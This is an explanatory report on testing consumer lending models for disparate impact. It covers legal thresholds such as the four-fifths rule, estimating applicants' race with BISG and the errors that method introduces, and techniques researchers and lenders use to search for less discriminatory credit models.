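The guidelines describe how agencies will use their discretion, and courts have not treated the 80 percent line as binding. *Jones v. City of Boston*, a dispute over drug tests in the Boston police department, shows one reason. Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine about 1.8 percent of the time, and white ones just under 0.3 percent. Black officers and cadets failed about six times as often, but their pass rate was at least 97 percent of the white rate.

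The trial judge sided with the city, reasoning that the four-fifths rule concerns selection, so failure rates were the wrong comparison (Califano and Kappelman, 2012). In 2014, the federal appeals court for the First Circuit disagreed and declined to require practical significance, calling the concept "impossible to define in even a remotely precise manner" (quoted in Maatman and Riley, 2014). In a later opinion, the First Circuit restated that the officers had passed the first step of a disparate impact claim, which left the other two steps for the trial court.

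Other courts do consider the size of a disparity. Relman Colfax cites a 1991 Second Circuit decision that found no disparate impact because a statistically significant gap was of "limited magnitude", and a 2021 Ninth Circuit decision that gives practical significance a role. *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* (Stenger, 2015) also argues for a practical test. The First Circuit fairly objected to asking juries to apply a line that nobody can define. But companies still need some line to decide which models to investigate, and the court accepted that a rule of thumb could help with that.

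### The thresholds lenders use

At Upstart, the monitor treated an approval gap as practically significant if the adverse impact ratio (AIR) was below 0.90, and a price gap if the standardized mean difference (SMD) was above 0.30. A gap also had to be statistically significant before the monitor would look for alternatives. Relman Colfax wrote in 2021 that many financial institutions use these thresholds internally.

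The monitor justified being stricter than the four-fifths rule on the practical ground that a lender can easily test changes to an automated model. An employer usually has much more trouble predicting what a different hiring test would do, so it has less basis for acting on a small gap.

A threshold can also make it easier to adopt a fairer model. In the monitor's hypothetical example, an alternative model raises the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the AIR for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A lender that counted every statistically significant decline against a model might reject this one. With a threshold of 0.90, the decline for women would not rule it out, because 0.98 is still above the threshold.

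But 0.90 is a convention, and a lender just above it can still face a claim. If a lender approves 80 percent of white applicants, an AIR of 0.90 means it approves 72 percent of Black applicants. For every 2,000 Black applicants, that is 160 fewer approvals than at equal rates. In interviews by Black and colleagues, lenders' staff described varying thresholds, and one engineer said there was "no black and white, right or wrong, answer here".

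### Choices that change the answer

A lender can change the ratio without changing the model, most easily by moving the cut-off. The table below assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, chosen so that the second row matches the running example.

| White approval rate | Black approval rate | AIR | Black refusal rate divided by white refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
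| 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 76% | 0.84 | 2.4 |
| 98% | 93% | 0.95 | 3.6 |

The SMD of the scores is about 0.57 in every row. As the lender approves more people, the AIR improves but the ratio of refusals gets worse, which is why the Boston drug test could show a small disparity on one measure and a large one on the other. The monitor tested Upstart's model using the limits of one large partner bank, which had the highest maximum interest rate. Partners with lower maximums would approve fewer applicants and might well have lower AIRs.

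The monitor excluded people who did not meet any partner bank's minimum requirements. It compared the applicant pools before and after that filter for the first quarter of 2021 and found very similar demographics. In its analysis, it also assigned every applicant the same loan amount and term so that differences in what people requested would not affect the result.

Testing each stage separately can hide a disparity, because the ratios multiply. If a lender's fixed rules and its model each have an AIR of 0.92, both pass, but the combined ratio is 0.85. A later stage can also offset a disparity from an earlier one. Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies usually don't examine the parts of a hiring process if its overall result shows no adverse impact. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that an employer can't use a balanced overall result as a defense when one stage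 disproportionately excludes a protected group.

Upstart's results also depended on which stage of the lending process was measured. In the first quarter of 2021, the approval gap for Black applicants was practically significant, but the gaps in price and predicted default risk were both below 0.30. A review of the model's scores alone would have missed the approval gap.

**Comparison group.** The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest rate, but Upstart's monitor compared racial groups with non-Hispanic white applicants. If the lender in the running example approved 88 percent of Asian applicants, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.68 under the guidelines' method and 0.75 under the monitor's.

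**Controls.** Some reviewers compare only applicants with similar credit histories. Suppose the lender sorts the 10,000 applicants by credit score:

| Credit score | White applicants | Black applicants | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,400 | 800 | 90% for both groups |
| Low | 1,600 | 1,200 | 40% for both groups |
| All | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% white, 60% Black |

The 20-point gap disappears after controlling for credit score. This suggests that the lender treats similar applicants alike, which is useful evidence about disparate treatment. New York's investigators looked for this kind of evidence when they examined Apple Card. For disparate impact, however, controlling for the score assumes that its use is justified and that no other score would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap. The later steps are supposed to test those assumptions, so the monitor used no credit controls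 at the first step.

**Pooling.** The arithmetic would be the same if the rows were two loan products instead of two score bands. Both groups would have the same approval rate within each product, but the combined figures would still show a 20-point gap because more Black applicants had applied for the product that is harder to get. A reviewer would need to ask why, since the lender's advertising or sales staff might have steered them there. Pooling products can also hide a gap in one behind good results in another.

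Pooling over time has similar risks, particularly if the model changes. Relman Colfax reported that Hispanic applicants at Upstart had a favorable AIR in early 2021 but an adverse one, still above 0.90, in the company's figures for early 2022. An average over the whole period could have hidden the change.

### Comparing predictions with past defaults

Some firms start from historical default rates rather than approval rates. A bank lawyer told Black and colleagues that the bank compares each group's historical default rate with the model's predictions. If the model doesn't widen the historical gap between groups, the bank considers its fair lending risk low and believes it has a satisfactory business justification for the disparity.

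This is a rough check of calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match actual outcomes. It can catch a model that exaggerates one group's risk, but it can't show how many applicants the lender would reject. For example, if 12 percent of Black borrowers and 6 percent of white borrowers defaulted in the past, a crude model could give every applicant their group's average. Its predictions would match the past default rates exactly, but a lender that refused anyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent would approve every white applicant and no Black applicants.

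A less extreme model could pass the bank's test while failing to identify the many Black applicants who would repay. The test doesn't include a search for another model that could identify them. The historical default rates also cover only people who got loans, and high interest rates may have caused some of the defaults.

### Small samples and many groups

In the 100-applicant example, refusing one more Black applicant would raise z from 1.87 to 2.31 and make the gap statistically significant. Since a single decision can change the result, reviewers often use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from the counts instead of approximating it. DCI Consulting (2010) lists it and the z-test as the two most common tests for adverse impact. For the original figures, it gives a probability of about 8 percent, compared with 6 percent from the z-test. To enlarge the sample,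 a lender can collect more months of data if the model stays the same, or run the model on past applicants it never scored. Outside mortgages, lenders usually have to estimate applicants' race, which adds another source of error.

Testing more groups and outcomes makes false alarms more likely. The monitor compared five groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian/Pacific Islander applicants, women, and people aged 62 or over) on three outcomes (approvals, prices and default risk), a total of 15 comparisons. If there were no real gaps and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent.

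The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent standard by the number of tests. With 15 tests, z must exceed about 2.9. The 2.5-point gap in the running example would no longer count as significant, but the 20-point gap easily would. The correction is too strict when the tests overlap. They overlap here because the same default prediction affects both the price and the approval. A lender could also add unimportant comparisons until an inconvenient result stopped being significant, so reviewers should choose the groups, outcomes and correction before they see the data.

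## How can a lender test by race when it does not record race?

Outside mortgage lending, most American lenders that test by race estimate it from each applicant's surname and address. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), gives a probability for each racial group. It is wrong about many individuals, and its errors can make an approval gap look larger or smaller than it is.

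### The ban on asking

Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* contains the main exceptions:

- **Home loans.** Lenders must ask for race, ethnicity and sex on many loans secured by a home.
- **Small-business loans.** Larger lenders will have to ask about a business's principal owners.
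- **Orders and settlements.** A lender may collect data that a court or enforcement agency requires, including under an agreement with a state attorney general.
- **Self-tests.** A lender may ask if the test meets the conditions for the self-test privilege. It must tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is checking its compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and that federal law bars it from discriminating on the basis of their answer or refusal.

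The Federal Reserve (2003) added the self-test exception when it decided to keep the ban for non-mortgage credit. The exception has since become riskier to use because a test for disparate impact may no longer qualify as a self-test under the CFPB's 2026 reading of the Act. If it doesn't, a lender that surveys applicants for such a test could lose both its permission to ask about race and the self-test privilege.

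The small-business requirement comes from a law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The CFPB's 2023 version covered owners' race, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation (Gillison, 2026). On May 1, 2026, the CFPB published a narrower version. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, it applies to lenders that make at least 1,000 small-business loans a year, up from 100, and leaves out agricultural loans, merchant cash advances and loans of $1,000 or less.

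Under the CFPB's narrowed small-business lending rule, about 280 lenders will have to report data, down from 2,500 under the old version, and the number of data fields falls from 81 to 13, according to Native Finance's *CFPB Finalizes Narrowed Small-Business Lending Data Rule*. The compliance date is January 1, 2028 (National Law Review, *CFPB Finalizes Slimmed-Down Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*, 2026). The CFPB acknowledged that the change could leave less data for fair lending enforcement, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Smaller lenders may still collect the data voluntarily if they follow the same procedures.

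### How BISG works

BISG comes from research on racial disparities in health care. It starts with census figures on the race of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for where the applicant lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula as:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the area, such as a census tract. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. Dividing by the sum over all groups makes the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

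In an invented example, a surname is 60 percent white, 35 percent Black and 5 percent other.

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Share of the whole group living in the tract | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 0.02% | 0.00012 | 25% |
| Black | 35% | 0.10% | 0.00035 | 73% |
| Other | 5% | 0.02% | 0.00001 | 2% |

The surname alone suggests that the applicant is white. But a Black person is five times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's census tract, so the surname and tract together suggest that the applicant is Black.

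The formula assumes that surname and location are independent among people of the same race. Relatives who share a surname and live near each other violate this assumption. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that broad racial categories also violate it. The "Asian" category, for example, includes Vietnamese and Indian Americans, who tend to have different surnames and may live in different neighborhoods.

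A newer version, BIFSG, also uses first names. Lenders can estimate sex from first names alone, using Social Security Administration name counts by birth year, as CFPB's *Preventing illegal discrimination in auto lending* describes.

### One label or several probabilities

A lender can use the probabilities to give each applicant a single label, usually by setting a threshold. The applicant in the example would count as Black with a threshold of 50 percent, but would drop out of the analysis with a threshold of 80 percent. Alternatively, the lender can weight each applicant by probability, so that the one in the example counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.25 of a white one.

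*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how each choice biases the measured gap. In its examples, a high-income neighborhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and a low-income neighborhood has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The lender knows only where each applicant lives. The first two rows below follow the paper's examples, and the third reverses the second.

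| Lending policy | True approval gap | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the high-income area and no one in the other | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves group B at a rate 10 points above group A in each area | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Approves group B at a rate 10 points below group A in each area | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

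Labels exaggerate the gap in all three rows because they put everyone in the high-income area into group A and everyone in the low-income area into group B, so the lender measures the gap between neighborhoods.

Weighting gives the right answer in the first row, where neighbors get the same decision whatever their race. Otherwise its error depends on how race and approval are related among people with the same surname and location:

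Bias = −E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] × [1/P(A) + 1/P(B)]

In the covariance, A is 1 for applicants in group A and 0 for everyone else, Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and Z is the information used to estimate race. P(A) and P(B) are the groups' shares of applicants. In the third row, the covariance is 0.021 in each neighborhood and each group makes up half the applicants, so weighting understates the gap by 0.084, or 8.4 points. Weighting therefore understates the gap when a lender treats Black applicants worse than white neighbors with the same surname, a pattern a reviewer would particularly want to find.

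Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on public mortgage data, estimating race from location alone. Labeling generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended strongly on the threshold, while weighting tended to understate it.

### How accurate are the estimates?

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) assessed BISG on mortgage applications, for which lenders record race. Adding up the BISG probabilities overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4 percent, according to Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026). That is a small error in the total, but a lender can estimate a group's size almost correctly and still place many of the wrong people in it.

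Some states record voters' race, so researchers can use voter files to check predictions of individuals' race. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative model for fair lending, reports that BISG had an overall error rate of 15.1 percent on Florida voters and missed 99 percent of people in the "Other" category. Xin and colleagues ran BIFSG on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina and gave each the most probable label.

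| Self-reported race | Voters | Labeled correctly | Labeled white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |

The paper gives a higher accuracy figure for Black voters, 74 percent, which is the share of people labeled Black who are Black. The method also labeled almost a third of Black voters white, and that error matters at least as much for a disparity test.

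If errors in labeling race are unrelated to lending decisions, they make the measured gap smaller than the true one. In the previous section's example of 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants, the adverse impact ratio was 0.75. With mislabeling between the two groups at North Carolina's rates, the lender would measure about 0.84. A true ratio of 0.88 would appear as 0.92, which is above the 0.90 threshold that many lenders use.

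But the errors in estimated race are often related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standardized driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. When they used self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Misclassifying voters' race should by itself have reduced that gap to $1.71, but the regression with estimated race gave $3.42.

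The likely reason is that both the premiums and the racial labels depend on location. A Black voter in a cheaper, mostly white area is likely to be labeled white, so the group labeled Black contains too many people from expensive areas. Controlling for age, sex and neighborhood conditions did not remove the exaggeration for Black voters. However, race could affect these premiums only through location, age and sex, so the exaggeration might be smaller for loan approvals, which depend on many other factors.

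Lending studies have also found errors in both directions. Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data, one written for a lenders' trade group, in which BISG overstated disparities. Greenwald and colleagues (2024), who used photographs as the benchmark for race, found that proxies understated disparities in small-business lending. *STRATA* puts the error in that study at up to 43 percent of the approval gap. A lender therefore can't apply one standard correction to every BISG result.

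### The Ally settlement

The dispute over BISG became public after December 2013, when the CFPB and the Justice Department reached a $98 million settlement with the auto lender Ally, including $80 million for borrowers. Ally bought loans from car dealers, who could add a markup to Ally's interest rate. The agencies alleged that minority borrowers paid higher markups than white borrowers, but Ally's loan files did not record race.

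Craig (2016), in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race*, objected that the CFPB could not know which borrowers belonged to a minority group, let alone which of them Ally had harmed. Craig expected that many of the people the CFPB contacted about payments would not belong to the groups it meant to compensate. In 2015, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the CFPB's work "junk science" in the title of a report.

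Craig's point is a stronger objection to the payments than to the finding of a disparity. Among 1,000 borrowers who each have a 73 percent probability of being Black, about 730 should be Black, and that estimate can be accurate enough for calculating an average markup. But if all 1,000 got a check, about 270 of the checks would go to people who are not Black, and Black borrowers with low estimated probabilities would get nothing.

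Some questions would have remained even with better data on race. The CFPB published its method and code the following year, but Orrick (2014) noted that the paper did not explain how the Bureau decided which borrowers were similar enough to compare, or how large a pricing gap it considered unlawful. The agencies later settled similar cases with Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota.

### Newer methods

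One approach is to improve the estimates. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, address the independence problem by adding voter-file data on where people with each surname live. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, add information about the setting, since people who apply for a particular loan may differ from other residents of their census tract. *STRATA* concentrates on errors that classify minority applicants as part of the majority group, because a model's overall accuracy can improve while these errors remain.

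McCartan and colleagues instead correct the disparity estimate, with a method called BIRDiE. It assumes that surname has no connection with the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. A simplified example with two surnames in one neighborhood shows the idea. The first surname is 90 percent white and 10 percent Black, the second is the reverse, and equal numbers of people have each. The lender approves 79 percent of applicants with the first surname and 71 percent with the second. If w and b are the white and Black approval rates, then:

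0.9w + 0.1b = 79 and 0.1w + 0.9b = 71

Solving gives w = 80 and b = 70, a gap of 10 points. Using labels would give a gap of 8 points, and using weights would give 6.4. The assumption is more plausible for a credit model that does not use surnames than for a loan officer who sees them, but it can still fail if a racial category combines groups with different surnames and finances.

A lender can also report a range for the gap. In the third policy in the neighborhood table, the lender approves 77 people in the high-income area and 23 in the other. If the lender assumes nothing about how race affects approvals within an area, the gap could be anywhere from 86 points in favor of group A to 6 points in favor of group B. Kallus and colleagues (2022), whose work Xin and colleagues summarize, developed a way to calculate such bounds. Using surnames would narrow the range, but the lender might still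 be unable to tell whether the gap exceeded its threshold.

### Characteristics that lenders seldom test

BISG covers only race and Hispanic ethnicity. The census does not ask about religion, so no official tables link surnames to faith. Neither surname nor address is a good guide to disability, and one specialist told Black and colleagues that disability data was "much, much more difficult" to collect. BISG only partly covers national origin because its Hispanic category combines groups such as Mexican and Cuban Americans. It also rarely identifies Native American and multiracial applicants correctly.

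Mortgage lenders have the same problem with religion and disability. The Fair Housing Act protects both, but lenders are not required to collect data on either. If a lender's file shows no disparity by religion, the lender has probably never tested for one.

### Asking applicants and other alternatives

Self-reported race would avoid most of these errors, and the self-test exception gives lenders a way to collect it, but Black and colleagues found that lenders generally don't. Because regulators accepted BISG, lenders could meet expectations without asking applicants their race, which Black and colleagues call a "perverse incentive." A lender that uses estimated race can also blame an unwelcome result on the estimation method.

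Applicants who are asked their race may suspect that the answer will affect the decision, and those who decline to answer may differ from those who respond. A survey sent after the decision would ease the first problem but not the second. A small survey can still help correct estimates for everyone else. LinkedIn's method, described in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), combines BISG with members' survey answers and uses encryption-based techniques to protect individual records.

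A trusted third party could hold the demographic data and give the lender only group results. Xin and colleagues point to British government work on such intermediaries. Using one would also keep race data away from the lender's model developers. Applicants would still have to provide the data, and an American lender would need to make sure the arrangement complies with Regulation B.

Lenders could also match applicants to public voter files in states that record race. The match would miss people who are not registered, including noncitizens, and could confuse people with the same name. As a simpler check, a bank that also makes mortgages can run BISG on its mortgage applicants, compare the resulting approval gap with the gap based on their recorded race, and put both figures in the file. BISG's error may be different for credit cards, where the applicants and lending criteria differ.

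## How do firms search for a less discriminatory model?

Most lenders search by removing one variable at a time, retraining the model and checking whether the gap between groups narrows. A few train thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest one that is accurate enough. Researchers have developed stronger methods that account for the disparity during training or use optimization software to find the fairest possible model of a given type.

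### Why alternatives exist

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues for searching because of model multiplicity, which means that almost any prediction problem has many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. For example, if the best achievable model gets one of ten applicants wrong, there can be ten such models, each wrong about a different applicant.

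These disagreements can add up to different approval rates. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and half of each group would repay.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Both models are correct for 80 percent of applicants, and both would earn the lender about the same profit. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer Model 2.

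Black, Koepke and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory one almost always exists, because real models make many errors that a different model could distribute more evenly. They concede that the improvement may be small. One experiment they cite found models within 1 percent of the original's accuracy that reduced racial disparity by more than 10 percent, but it concerned criminal risk scores, not credit. Their argument about errors also shows only that a fairer set of decisions exists. A lender still needs a model that can reach those decisions using the information it has about applicants.

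### Dropping one variable at a time

The simplest search, known as drop-one analysis, has four steps:

1. Measure the baseline model's accuracy and disparity.
2. Remove one variable, retrain the model on the rest and measure both again.
3. Put the variable back and repeat with the next one.
4. Choose the version with the smallest disparity among those that are accurate enough.

Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed named this as their main method. A former regulator said that removing or changing variables "tends to be as far as companies go."

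The method works poorly when variables overlap, as they usually do in a machine-learning model. For example, a lender's model might use both the time an applicant has spent at their current address and the number of addresses they have had in three years.

| Version | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.780 | 0.78 |
| Without time at current address | 0.780 | 0.78 |
| Without number of addresses | 0.779 | 0.79 |
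| Without either | 0.777 | 0.86 |

When two variables carry much the same information, removing only one changes little. Drop-one analysis removes variables one at a time, so it never tests the model without both. A lender with 300 variables would need 300 runs to test removing each one and 44,850 to test removing every pair, and it could never test every possible combination. Several interviewees thought that complex models required newer methods, and one engineer called drop-one "an old school method."

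### Training many candidates

A lender makes dozens of choices while building a model, and changing any of them could make the model fairer. It can define default as 12, 16 or 20 weeks of missed payments. It can fill in missing data differently, try other combinations of variables, switch to another type of model, or change settings such as the number of decision trees. It trains a model for each combination of choices, discards the inaccurate ones and compares the rest on data it kept out of training.

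The choice of what a model predicts can greatly affect how it treats different groups. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes research on models for selecting tax returns to audit. When researchers predicted how much tax a person had failed to report, instead of whether they had underreported at all, the recommended audits shifted away from Black and lower-income taxpayers.

Only a few interviewees said their companies trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the baseline model. One engineer's company limited the number of models it trained and used the measured disparity to guide the search. Its legal and compliance staff approved this approach because the developers kept demographic data out of the training itself.

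Other lenders restrict this kind of search. At one bank, developers can use a tool that estimates a model's disparity without showing them anyone's race, but the bank limits how many times they can run it. A lawyer there worried that someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information. At some lenders, developers may not see the disparity results at all. One engineer said the fair lending staff would tell developers to change a model, but the developers "wouldn't know how to change it."

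Upstart's monitor found its alternatives by combining two of these techniques, trying different subsets of the inputs and different training settings. The alternatives narrowed the approval gap for both Black and Hispanic applicants. The monitor published these results almost two years after its appointment, and by then Upstart had replaced the model. Developers who search while building a model avoid that delay.

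### Making disparity part of the training

Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its prediction errors. A developer can add a penalty for disparity:

Loss = prediction error + λ × disparity

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Raising λ narrows the gap but makes the model less accurate. The developer usually tries several values and compares the results.

Another approach uses an adversary, a second model trained to predict each applicant's group from the first model's score. Training penalizes the first model whenever the adversary predicts well, until the scores reveal little about group membership. One engineer who had used a version of this method called it "way more impactful than the old drop-one analysis."

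Such methods are rare in lending. They normally use demographic data during training, and many lenders fear that this would count as disparate treatment.

The results of a search can also depend on how the data is divided. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using a free software package to reduce the approval gap between men and women. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, had an average gap of 20 percentage points on the test data, while the other three types averaged 9 to 11. On one division, however, its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four, so a developer who reported only that division could make it look like the fairest type.

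The improvement can also disappear when a model is used on a different population. When the researchers trained a logistic regression on data from one part of Boston and used it in another, its gap rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points.

### Searching exactly

A search that finds nothing usually leaves open the possibility that a better search would have succeeded. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can rule this out for one type of model. It starts from the baseline model f₀ and solves the following problem:

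Minimize Δ(f) over all models f of the chosen type, subject to

FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀) + ε₂

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of good borrowers the model rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters it approves. The method limits both because a lender loses interest on the good borrowers it rejects and principal on the defaulters it approves. The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ can be zero, in which case the alternative must match or beat the baseline on both rates.

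Δ is the disparity, which the researchers measured as the difference between groups in the false negative rate. A gap of 10 percentage points means that the model refuses good borrowers from one group 10 points more often than those from another. Disparate impact claims usually start from the difference in approval rates, which the method can also minimize.

The researchers searched only linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve everyone whose total is above a cut-off. Their software assigns each applicant a 1 if the model is wrong about them and a 0 if it is right. It then works through the possible weights in batches, discarding a batch once it can prove that no model in it would beat the best one found so far.

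As it runs, the software tracks the smallest gap found so far and a lower limit that no linear model can beat on that data. If the two numbers are equal, the search has found the best possible linear model for that data. If the lower limit is close to the baseline's gap, or no linear model satisfies both error limits, the lender has proof that no worthwhile linear alternative exists for that data. If time runs out first, the difference between the two numbers is the most that further searching could reduce the gap.

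Gillis and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets: 10,459 applicants for home equity credit lines, 1,000 German borrowers, and 32,561 people whose incomes a model had to predict. They compared people with thin credit files to everyone else in the home equity data, and men to women in the other two datasets. They trained each baseline model on 60 percent of the data, searched for an alternative on 20 percent, and kept 20 percent for a final test. They ran 18 searches, covering two types of baseline model and three lending scenarios for each dataset.

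The software found a model with a smaller gap in all 18 searches, and in 14 it proved within an hour that the result was the best possible. The gap was still smaller on the final test data in 15 searches. The table shows the results for logistic regression in the standard scenario, with the baseline's figure before the alternative's.

| Dataset | Gap, search data | Gap, test data | Good borrowers refused, test data | Defaulters approved, test data |
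|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity | 13.9 → 3.3 points | 10.2 → 2.3 points | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit | 12.3 → 0 points | 6.9 → 4.7 points | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Income | 0.9 → 0 points | 4.7 → 4.3 points | 84.1% → 82.8% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

For the income data, "good borrowers" and "defaulters" stand for people with high and low incomes.

The error rates are less encouraging than the gaps. On the final test data, only two of the 18 alternatives, both for the income data, matched or beat the baseline on both error rates. The German alternative approved 62 percent of defaulters, which no lender would accept. The search had fitted it to only about 200 people using 56 variables, so it reflected some quirks of that sample. The home equity result is more useful because it reduced the gap by almost 8 points and raised each error rate by about 1 point, a tradeoff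 that a lender and a regulator could reasonably debate.

A certificate from this method covers only linear models, and only for the particular data, variables and disparity measure used. A random forest or a new variable might still do better. Gillis and colleagues also advise against simply adopting the model the search finds, and would instead treat it as a reason for the lender to improve its own.

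### How small can the gap get?

A lender might argue that it can't close the gap because the groups repay at different rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated when this is true. They define a model's utility as the share of good borrowers it approves minus w times the share of defaulters it approves, where w reflects the cost of a default. A model with no gap in approval rates can match the baseline's utility unless the baseline exceeds:

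U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, w × n₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

Group 1 has the higher repayment rate. Groups 1 and 2 have n₁ and n₂ applicants, with repayment rates r₁ and r₂. Across both groups, there are n₊ good borrowers and n₋ defaulters.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, with repayment rates of 94 and 88 percent. If w is 1, the limit is 1 − (1,000/1,820) × 0.06, or about 0.97. With that weight, a model's utility at its best cut-off equals its KS statistic. A baseline with a KS of 0.50, like the one in the specialist's example, is far below the limit.

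The lender therefore can't rely on different repayment rates alone to show that a gap is unavoidable. But the calculation assumes that someone knows in advance who will repay. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may not be able to build some of the models that are possible in theory.

The difficulty of the search is also a poor excuse for a lender that misses a much fairer model. The researchers proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. But they also showed that a fast method can get as close to the best answer as desired if it has full information about the population. Real lenders have less information than that, so the result is weaker evidence against them in practice.

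It is harder to decide whether a model proposed in court is a genuine alternative. Anyone can write a rule that memorizes past applicants and scores perfectly on accuracy in one dataset and on disparity in another, but it would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative as a model that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to use judgment in applying this definition, for instance if a plaintiff offered a complex neural network to replace a simple model built on limited data.

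### Do the gains hold for new applicants?

Laufer and colleagues also tested a simple search that retrains the same type of model with small random changes. For each method, they trained 10,000 versions, drew up to 100 at random, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured its gap on another.

Every method reduced the gap on the income data, by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points. Random forests also gained a little utility, while logistic regression lost some. No reduction was statistically significant on the German credit data, which has far fewer records and started with a small gap.

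The researchers also checked how often the chosen model was still the fairest of its 100 candidates on the new data. It was 30 to 73 percent of the time for the income data, but only 0.4 to 1.8 percent for the German data, about the same as picking a model at random. A lender with few records can therefore choose the model that tests as fairest and learn almost nothing about which one will be fairest on new data. Even a careful lender will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, so finding one in its log does not prove bad faith.

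More recent research asks when retraining stops being worthwhile. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, tell the lender to stop when the expected benefit of one more model falls below its cost. The expected reduction in the gap equals the chance that the next model is better, multiplied by the average improvement if it is. The improvement can't exceed the current gap. With t models trained and a 5 percent risk of error, the chance is at most:

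p = 1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

After 60 models, p is about 11 percent, so if the smallest gap so far is 10 points, the next model should reduce it by no more than 1.1 points on average. After 1,000 models, the limit is about 0.1 points.

These limits are cautious. In experiments with income, employment and real mortgage data, the actual benefit of training another model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10. But the calculation applies only to repeating the same training procedure, so a lender that gains little from more runs should try different variables or another type of model. Hays and colleagues point out that a regulator could see a million further runs as misdirected effort.

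*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether any less discriminatory alternative exists, designed for repayment data that leaves out rejected applicants. The test assumes that there is no alternative unless the data provides strong evidence of one. A lender with little data could easily pass, because small samples seldom provide such evidence.

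### Improving several groups at once

A model that narrows the gap for one group can widen it for another. One engineer described having to work across a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups, and interviewees said it was hard to reduce every disparity at once. Researchers have studied the problem at length but have produced few tools that lenders can use.

The choice of rule can decide which model wins. The adverse impact ratios below are invented, and all four models are equally accurate.

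| Model | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

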